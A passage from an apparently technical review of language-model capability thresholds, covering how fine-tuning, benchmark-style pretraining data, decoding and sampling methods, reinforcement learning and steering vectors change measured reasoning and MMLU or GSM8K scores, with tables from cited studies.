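where a and b are lists of numbers and s is a fixed scale. A table with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns has 9 million weights, but only 6,000 numbers determine a rank-1 change to it. This moved the threshold about as far as full tuning did.

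With so little room for change, the models probably did not learn the content of 57 subjects during tuning. They more likely learned to match answers to letters, a skill that weak models lacked in the OLMES comparison of formats. The negative result for prompts is less certain, because longer prefixes made training unstable and, as Snell and colleagues note, hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have had more effect. They also leave open whether tuning exposes an existing ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have produced.

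### Fifty-six models with the same preparation

Tuning can also help explain why recent small models do so much better than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted this formula to the scores:

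accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training compute, c is the threshold on the logarithmic scale, and r is the score expected from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same preparation. For MMLU, they tuned the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math problems with solutions. After tuning, both leads shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more from the tuning, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance.

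Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the likely cause "training on the test task". A developer might add instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions, or choose data because it raises benchmark scores. These practices differ from leaking the test questions into the training data. Reports on new models began to mention these practices in late 2023, which is why the dividing line falls there.

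Two of their examples fit odd results from the comparison of formats. StableLM 2's developers reworked some of its pretraining data to resemble question answering, and its 1.6-billion-parameter model could use answer letters when several 7-billion-parameter models could not. The Allen Institute added instruction data to the pretraining of OLMo 1.7, whose MMLU score rose far more in the multiple-choice format than in the cloze format.

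As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap using only older models, by comparing tuned copies with the originals. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Further tuning of both groups reduced the leads to 0.6 points. On GSM8K, a classifier given only compute and accuracy distinguished newer models from older ones 74% of the time, but distinguished newer models from tuned older ones only 52.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

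Date may not be the best way to divide the models. Those trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, and fine-tuning all the models equally closed these gaps too. This fits the explanation that preparation for the tests matters more than a model's age.

On harder tests, the same tuning didn't always close the gap. On MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Part of the reason may be that the tuning data didn't match the tests well, since its questions mostly had four options and its math examples used less of the notation found in MATH. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remaining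 lead was no longer statistically significant.

Recent small models were also trained with more compute than older models of the same size. Llama 3 8B, for example, used about as much as Llama 2 70B and performs about as well. These results suggest that more of the training also resembled the tests. But such training is not always superficial, because a model pretrained on grade-school math can solve more math problems, even if an older model could have learned the same thing from the same material.

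### Changing the format without tuning

Changing how MMLU is scored shows what kind of preparation mattered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same models on MMLU in the cloze format, and converted ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use that format, to multiple choice. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal tuning |
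|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If newer models had memorized the tests or knew more, they should also have led in the cloze format. Tuning on questions from other benchmarks closed the gaps on all three tests, so practice with the type of question was enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more.

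### A threshold that falls with each batch of examples

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far tuning shifts the compute thresholds. They tested only the older models, at several points during tuning, and refitted the threshold each time. The shift is the untuned threshold divided by the tuned one.

| Tuning examples | MMLU threshold (FLOPs) | Shift | GSM8K threshold (FLOPs) | Shift |
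|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1 | 2.2 × 10²² | 1 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 2.3 | not reported | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 12 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 23 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 5.2 |
| 320,000 | not reported | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 17 |

After 64,000 examples, the MMLU threshold fell about 23-fold, from roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to one with 410 million. With 16,000 examples, the MMLU threshold fell twelvefold, but the GSM8K threshold fell only 2.4-fold.

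One would expect this difference if tuning for MMLU mostly taught the models to use answer letters, while tuning for GSM8K also taught them math. The GSM8K examples contained full solutions, and one of the two collections, MetaMathQA, consists partly of rewritten problems from GSM8K's training set. The 17-fold shift is therefore not a measure of latent ability. The MMLU shift is better evidence of such ability, since the cloze results suggest that the untuned models already had the knowledge.

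The tuning itself used very little compute. The math collection has about 200 million tokens, and the full procedure went through it three times. For a model with 7 billion parameters:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

That is 0.03% of the 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs that Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B. A small amount of well-chosen data can shift a threshold as much as a large increase in general pretraining, at least on the task the data was chosen for.

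With more tuning, accuracy also rose less suddenly as compute increased. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before tuning and 95% after tuning on 64,000 examples. On GSM8K, it explained 52% before tuning and 86% after 320,000 examples.

Some researchers argue that sharp thresholds come from all-or-nothing scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for a probability. For one question it is:

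Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. MMLU still showed a sharp improvement under this measure, as did ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the multiple-choice format, at around 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs. In the cloze format, the last two improved smoothly even when the measure was plain accuracy. On these tests, the format therefore accounted for more of the jump than the choice between accuracy and Brier score.

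### Instruction tuning at smaller and smaller scales

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks written as instructions so that it can follow instructions for new tasks. It also once appeared to need a very large model. In the emergent-abilities paper, Wei and colleagues report that the technique used for Google's FLAN lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion.

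The threshold soon fell when Sanh and colleagues got similar behavior from T0, which has 11 billion parameters. T0 is a version of Google's T5, and pretraining the T5 model of that size took about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a quarter of the figure for FLAN's 68-billion-parameter model. T5 also has a different architecture, with separate parts for processing the input and generating the output, and Wei and colleagues note that such models usually do better after fine-tuning. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT on human demonstrations and ratings, and human raters judged its 1.3-billion-parameter version better than much larger models.

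These three results show that the 68-billion figure was specific to one method, and that smaller models can also learn to follow instructions. They don't establish a single threshold, because the models differ in architecture, tuning data and the tests used.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's tuning improved instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, although it used only about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. They multiplied two lower bounds to get this figure. Tuning on demonstrations helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and training on human preferences then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. The estimate probably overstates the gain in general ability, because the second stage optimized the ratings that also served as the test. The tuned models did not improve on many standard language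 tests.

### Small models trained on a large model's steps

Chain of thought is a stronger test case, because small models in 2022 gained little from being prompted for it. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) tested whether small models could learn it from a larger one. They told OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to think step by step, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on them.

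The table shows accuracy (%). The first column of scores is for a model prompted with worked examples, the second is for one tuned on answers alone, and the next three are for models tuned on the teacher's steps. "Varied" means the training data had up to 64 different solutions for each problem.

| Task | 6.7B, prompted | 6.7B, answers only | 0.3B, steps | 6.7B, steps | 6.7B, varied steps | Teacher |
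|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 10.0 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP | 11.3 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K | 2.5 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 6.8 | not tested | 40.3 |
| Last letters | 0.7 | 32.7 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Coin flips | 40.0 | 72.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 24.7 | 76.2 | 32.7 | 56.8 | not tested | 61.8 |

On the last-letter task, a fine-tuned model with 300 million parameters did far better than a prompted model 22 times its size. The fine-tuned model also solved almost every coin problem. Each task has a fixed procedure, which a small model can evidently learn through training and carry out. The prompted models scored low because they couldn't pick up the procedure from a few examples, or couldn't apply it reliably.

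On GSM8K, by contrast, the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved less than 7% of the problems even after tuning. The filter may have left it with little to learn from, since the teacher solved only 40% of the test problems. The much larger set of examples used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a bigger effect. Varied solutions helped on MultiArith and SVAMP, which also suggests that the amount of data limited the students.

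Fine-tuning on written reasoning steps did not always work better than fine-tuning on answers alone. On CommonsenseQA, models tuned on answers alone did much better. On SVAMP, tuning on steps worked better only when the training data had many solutions per problem.

Ho and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the gains. Many of the datasets reuse the same sentence patterns, so randomly dividing the problems into training and test sets puts similar ones in both. When they kept whole patterns out of the training set, the students still showed meaningful reasoning. They also found reasoning mistakes in 27.6% of the teacher's solutions that reached the correct answer on a set of date problems. Filtering experiments suggested that these flawed solutions could still help the students, much as invalid examples in prompts had helped larger models.

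Ho and colleagues warn that their results do not disprove the emergence of chain-of-thought reasoning in large models, because their method relies on fine-tuning. If a small model can reason about coin flips after training on thousands of solutions, that does not show it could do so before. They also think that the method works because each task covers a narrow domain, and that it may fail where reasoning draws on broad knowledge.

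Later work tried broader training. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that Microsoft tuned on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, though the estimate depends on a guess about ChatGPT's training compute. The tuning used about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training.

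### Prompting in units of training compute

The same measure can be used to compare tuning with prompting. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so most of their estimates come from published cases in which a smaller model with a better prompt beat a larger one without it. All PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their sizes is also the ratio of their training compute.

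| Prompt | Test | Evidence | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | GSM8K and MAWPS | PaLM 62B gained more from steps than from growing to 540B | about 9 |
| Chain of thought | Sports sentences | Steps helped PaLM 8B and 62B more than the next size up | about 9 |
| Chain of thought | Last letters, two-word names | PaLM 8B gained more from steps than from growing to 540B | more than 67 |
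| Chain of thought | Last letters, longer names | PaLM 62B gained more from steps than from growing to 540B | more than 9 |
| Text showing how to follow instructions | Human ratings of GPT-3 | The prompt helped more than a 130-fold increase in size | more than 130 |

These figures are less precise than they look, because PaLM has only three sizes. The ratios between them are about 8, 9 and 67, so a method that compares sizes can hardly give any other values. The true gain on GSM8K could be 10 or 50, and this method would still give about 9.

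Where no direct comparison was available, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points, s, for each tenfold increase in compute. An improvement of g points then gives:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score, a prompt that also adds 10 points is worth 10 times as much compute. If the tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same 10 points from a prompt are worth 100,000 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues point out that a huge figure can therefore mean that extra compute barely helps on the test. By this method, tuning PaLM on scientific text was worth 1,700 times as much compute on MATH and 5 times as much on GSM8K. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

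On the last-letter task, the gain of more than 67 partly reflects how little increasing model size helped without reasoning steps. The estimates also come from papers that introduced the techniques, and those papers may have featured the tests where the techniques worked best. When Davidson and colleagues used results from models tested in 2023, they found smaller gains from chain of thought.

Given these limits, the estimates for prompting and tuning overlap. On GSM8K, chain of thought shifted PaLM by a factor of 9 or more in training compute, and tuning on 320,000 examples shifted the threshold by a factor of 17. The first factor comes from comparing models at the same accuracy, well above chance, and the second from comparing the points at which accuracy starts to rise, so they measure slightly different things. The models in the second study also had worked examples in their prompts before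 and after tuning, so the 17-fold shift is in addition to any effect of the prompt.

### Predicting the gain across model families

Comparisons within one model family include too few sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead combined 77 base models from 21 families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so comparing them required a common scale that didn't depend on compute.

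Researchers built a measure of language models' general ability from their scores on standard tests. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so principal component analysis, a statistical method, can summarize the scores in a few numbers. The first number, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each model family, the first number rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

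To predict a new test, Ruan and colleagues combined the three numbers into a single score, P, and converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−P))

They then expressed P in familiar units by asking how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. If P = w × log C + b for the Llama 2 family, the equivalent compute is:

log C′ = (P − b) / w

If w is 0.8 and b is −18, with logarithms to base 10, a model with P = 0.4 is equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ FLOPs. If its own training took 10²² FLOPs, it used its compute ten times as efficiently as Llama 2 for that test.

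"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted two curves that predicted a model's GSM8K score from its scores on other standard benchmarks. One curve was for direct answers and the other for chain-of-thought prompts with eight worked examples. Both were fitted to the 47 models that had no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then used to predict the scores of the 30 that had more. They predicted these scores fairly accurately, and better than curves based on model size or compute. The benefit of chain of thought was therefore more predictable than its sudden appearance in 2022 had suggested, and could be estimated from weak models, given enough of them.

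The two curves also lead to a formula for how the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. For one family, let x be the logarithm of compute, and let the scores be w₀x + b₀ for direct answers and w₁x + b₁ for chain of thought. The gain then follows from:

log(gain) = [(w₁ − w₀)x + b₁ − b₀] / w₀

The gain is constant only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose the slope is 1 without chain of thought (w₀) and 1.5 with it (w₁), and the curves cross at 10²² FLOPs, the technique threshold. Chain of thought then has the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3 at 10²³ FLOPs and by 10 at 10²⁴.

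Ruan and colleagues found that most model families benefited from chain of thought in similar ways, with two exceptions. Microsoft's Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, started to benefit much earlier than the others but improved more slowly afterward. DeepSeek's code models showed a milder version of the same pattern. The prompt was the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. Ruan and colleagues attribute it to pretraining data.

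Ruan and colleagues' method doesn't show what that data contributed. It assumes that the standard tests measure general ability, but those tests include MMLU in its multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 looked very different on MMLU and GSM8K, but followed nearly the same trend once they had the same fine-tuning. Some of what looks like efficient use of compute may therefore come from earlier practice on similar tasks. Ruan and colleagues didn't include fine-tuning in their study, so we can't tell from it whether Phi would keep its early start if every family had the same practice.

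## Sampling and decoding experiments without special prompts

Worked examples and instructions add to the prompt, and fine-tuning changes the weights, so any gain could come from those changes. Researchers can avoid this by giving a model only the question and changing how they select tokens from its predictions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. If some of the less probable outputs contain correct reasoning, that reasoning can't have come from examples or instructions in the prompt, because there were none.

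### Branching on the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, put only the question in the prompt, between the labels "Q:" and "A:" so that a base model would answer it. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, starts by listing the 10 most probable first tokens of the answer. The model continues greedily from each one, which gives 10 complete answers. A program then picks the one with the highest confidence:

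Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

where n is the number of tokens in the final answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at each of those positions. If the final answer is the single token "8", with a probability of 0.96, and the runner-up has 0.01, Δ is 0.95.

The table shows some of the Mistral 7B base model's answers to a question about apples. One person has 3, her father has 2 more than she does, and the model has to say how many they have in total.

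| Rank of the first token | What the model wrote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 5 | 0.227 |
| 2 | The question again | 0.722 |
| 3 | We have 5 apples | 0.317 |
| 4 | The father has 5 and I have 3, so 8 in total | 0.956 |
| 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 for the father, then 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.931 |

Greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, but two of the lower-ranked openings lead to correct steps. The model's confidence in its answer is high when it writes out steps first, presumably because the last number then follows from those steps.

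On the first 100 GSM8K problems, the most confident answer from Google's PaLM-2 Large included reasoning steps 88 times. Choosing that answer solved 72 of the problems, compared with 44 for greedy decoding. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability solved only 37, so the model often gave correct solutions a lower probability than wrong ones.

The next table gives accuracy (%) on all of GSM8K, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step".

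| Prompt | Decoding | Mistral 7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Greedy | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Question only | Vote among 10 samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Question only | Chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| With instruction | One answer | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| With instruction | Vote among 10 samples | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| With instruction | Chain-of-thought decoding, answers pooled | 48.4 | 87.0 |

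For Mistral, changing the decoding helped more than adding the instruction did, though it required generating ten answers instead of one. For PaLM-2, the gain was 70% as large as the instruction's. Ordinary sampling from the question alone helped much less because, although both models could produce the reasoning steps, they nearly always began with a direct answer.

Wang and Zhou also tested four sizes of PaLM-2, labeled X-Small to Large. Chain-of-thought decoding raised their accuracy on GSM8K by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another task asked whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. With greedy decoding, accuracy stayed flat as the models grew, and the largest model scored only 57%. With chain-of-thought decoding, it scored 95%. A chart made with greedy decoding would have shown no task threshold, although the larger models could evidently recall the year and then check whether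 it was even.

The method helped much less on problems with more steps. On the coin task, it raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 53% to 57% with three. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce correct reasoning when a solution needed one or two steps, but began to struggle at three. On sentences about sports, accuracy barely changed (58.8% before and 58.0% after). They conclude that on artificial tasks like these, worked examples mostly teach the model how to solve the task.

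### Counting a problem as solved after k tries

Chain-of-thought decoding looks at only ten answers. Other researchers draw hundreds and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per try | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
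|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 81.5% | nearly 100% |

Because p is unknown, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random group of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

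In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per problem, the model solved 49.5% of GSM8K and 7.9% of a 500-problem subset of MATH. With 256 answers, it solved 97.7% and 72.0%. Li and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that mathematical ability appears only in very large models, and argue that the model's main weakness is inconsistency. As they increased the fine-tuning data to 960,000 solutions, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose to 82.6%, while accuracy with 256 answers leveled off.

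These outputs came from a base model that they had first tuned on 7,500 problems with solutions. They assume that so little tuning adds no ability. But in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, training on 16,000 worked problems lowered the GSM8K threshold 2.4-fold, so the tuning here may have added some ability.

### Base models against their reinforcement-trained versions

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a right answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of at least 7 billion parameters with versions trained this way. The math prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but included no worked examples. The table shows pass@k (%) for Qwen2.5 7B during one training run. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems,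 and MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Version | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the score with one try, but with 256 tries the base model did about as well or better. This can happen when training makes a model more consistent on some problems and worse on others. A model that solves every problem a tenth of the time scores 10% with one try and nearly 100% with 256. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest scores 60% in both cases.

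Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math contest, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems with repeated sampling. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. They write in their summary that base models consistently overtake the trained ones, but some of their results don't show this lead. Models trained with five other algorithms scored within about 2 points of the base model at 256 tries, and on MATH500 all five scored slightly higher than it did.

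By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k tested, as would be expected if it had learned something new.

### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses can raise the score substantially when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would be right 0.1% of the time. By the formula above, it would "solve" about 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. Language models can guess better than that because they can rule out implausible numbers.

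Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read the solutions to the hardest questions, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 such questions that the base model answered correctly had at least one valid chain of thought. On AIME, the figure was 5 of 6, with one more case unclear. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests. However, the base models in those comparisons already had some fine-tuning.

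Even reading the solutions doesn't settle every case. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns how many of a town's 900 residents own four things. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the model wasn't guessing, but a strict checker would reject the solution.

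*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built such a check into the measure. An answer counts only if the number and the reasoning are both correct. If only one of the 2 right answers in the earlier example had valid reasoning, the score for k = 3 would fall from 53% to 30%. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each solution several times.

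Requiring valid reasoning changed the results most on the hardest problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5 32B caught up with its reinforcement-trained version under ordinary pass@k, but the trained version stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be valid. On MATH500 and AMC23, an easier contest, the base model produced valid solutions within a few tries, so training made little difference. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained version showed no improvement.

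The stricter measure therefore undermines the claim that reinforcement learning only rearranges abilities a base model already has, at least on hard contest problems. It mostly doesn't affect the case for latent ability on easier problems. The comparison covers only one pair of models, both large. Wen and colleagues also count incomplete reasoning as wrong, which could penalize a base model that reasons correctly but skips steps.

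### Sharpening a model's probabilities

Pass@k requires an answer key to tell which of the tries is correct. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for a way to get one better answer from a base model using only its own probabilities. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw a whole solution x with a probability proportional to:

p(x)^α

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the solution and α is usually 4. A solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

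Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, raises probabilities to a power in the same way but does so one token at a time. Suppose a model can write only three solutions. One starts with "First" and has a probability of 40%, and two start with "The" and have 30% each. With α = 4, the chances of getting the single most probable solution are:

low temperature: 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) ≈ 16%

power sampling: 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) ≈ 61%

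A real model could write too many solutions to list, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The program writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. The more probable a version is, the more often the program keeps it. Ten rewrites per block use about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows accuracy (%) on MATH500 with one final answer per problem.

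| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Without any training, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on the two Qwen models. But low temperature alone produced about 60% to 80% of the gain. The smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), had already been instruction-tuned, so the smallest true base models here have 7 billion parameters.

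Later work has confirmed the effect in some settings and questioned it in others. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main finding with a cheaper procedure, and *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 settings while running 7 to 40 times faster. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that drawing several ordinary answers and picking the best-scoring one often worked as well or better, and that accurate sharpening helped only when the model already suited the task fairly well. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), giving more probable solutions more weight in a vote did worse than a plain vote in all six settings on contest mathematics and physics, by up to 18 points. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 20 problems and found that the best α varies from question to question.

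Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on smaller and newer models, including Llama 3.2 3B and the base version of Qwen3 4B. It added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH500, far less than Karan and Du's headline gains. Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline, which used a temperature of 0.6 and so already sharpened the output. Power sampling made Qwen3 4B more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't increase the number it solved at least once in eight tries, which was 400 of the 500 with power sampling and 408 without it.

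Power sampling favors the most probable text, which helps only if that text tends to be correct. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Researchers can also make a behavior more likely as a model writes by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they then found a vector that made the base model more likely to write such sentences.

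The base model generated the text while the trained model processed it. Where the two models would have produced different tokens, the trained model's internal state determined which vector to apply. The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5 base models and their reinforcement-trained versions.

| Parameters | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, trained | MATH500, base | MATH500, steered | MATH500, trained |
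|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| 1.5B | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
| 32B | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |

Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average and affected only 5 to 12% of the tokens. Steering with random vectors made the models worse than no steering. For models trained on another model's solutions, steering closed only 11% of the gap on average, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that such training adds something new.

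The 0.5-billion-parameter model, the smallest in any of these experiments, gained 18 points on GSM8K, but the gain depended on the trained model. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to predict the trained model's tokens, and the trained model controlled when the vectors were applied. The unsteered 32-billion-parameter model scored below the 7-billion one on both tests, so its baseline probably understates its ability.

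*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that vectors taken from a base model made its reasoning-trained version backtrack, but had no such effect on the base model itself. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that base models can already reason. A base model may represent something useful for reasoning without using it for that purpose.

Zhang and colleagues instead changed how the model's answer began. On 120 AIME problems, the base version of Qwen3 4B got 10.0% right with one try, and the version trained with reinforcement learning got 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%, closing about a third of the gap. Like "First," in the experiments by Kojima and colleagues, the word doesn't tell the model how to solve the problem, so this part of the gain is good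 evidence of latent ability.

They closed most of the remaining gap, raising the score to 18.4%, by using the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, but responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made roughly 250 choices per solution, each with access to the problem and the work so far. Some of these choices changed numbers, and together they could supply part of a solution. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's frequent checking, cut the score to 4.5%.

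### Present but improbable

A single test score can't distinguish the low success rates in these results from inability. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will usually fail a test that allows one answer, just like a model that can never solve it. Drawing more samples helps, but even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

A rare success isn't a dependable ability either. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that repeated sampling makes a correct solution more likely to be available but doesn't ensure that anyone selects it. A success rate of 1% may be useful with a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a program, but without one a user will mostly see wrong answers.

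The task threshold depends on the number of tries as well as the prompt. On the 120 AIME problems, the Qwen3 4B base model solved 20.8% within four tries, slightly more than the 19.8% the 8B version solved in one. If the answers can be checked, four tries made up for having half as many parameters.

The evidence that small models can reason without examples in the prompt is strongest on grade-school problems and simple questions of one or two steps, and it comes from models released in 2023 or later. None of these experiments drew hundreds of answers from the small models of 2020 to 2022, so they can't show whether those models lacked this ability or had it but rarely showed it.

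## Theory and synthetic tasks on why steps help and why scale matters

Experiments on trained models can identify the scale at which written steps begin to help, but they rarely explain why steps don't help sooner or later. Theory suggests several reasons, and researchers have tested some of them by training small models on artificial data whose structure they know completely.

### Four steps in a row

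Suppose a problem takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = pⁿ

Written steps beat direct answering when pⁿ is greater than d, where p is the success rate on each step, n is the number of steps, and d is the success rate of direct answers. The technique threshold is therefore the scale at which p reaches d^(1/n). With four steps and a direct success rate of 0.15, p must reach about 0.62. The model scores 0.13 with steps at p = 0.6, slightly worse than without them, and 0.66 at p = 0.9.

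PaLM's GSM8K scores give a rough idea of p in real models. The last two columns assume that every problem takes four steps.

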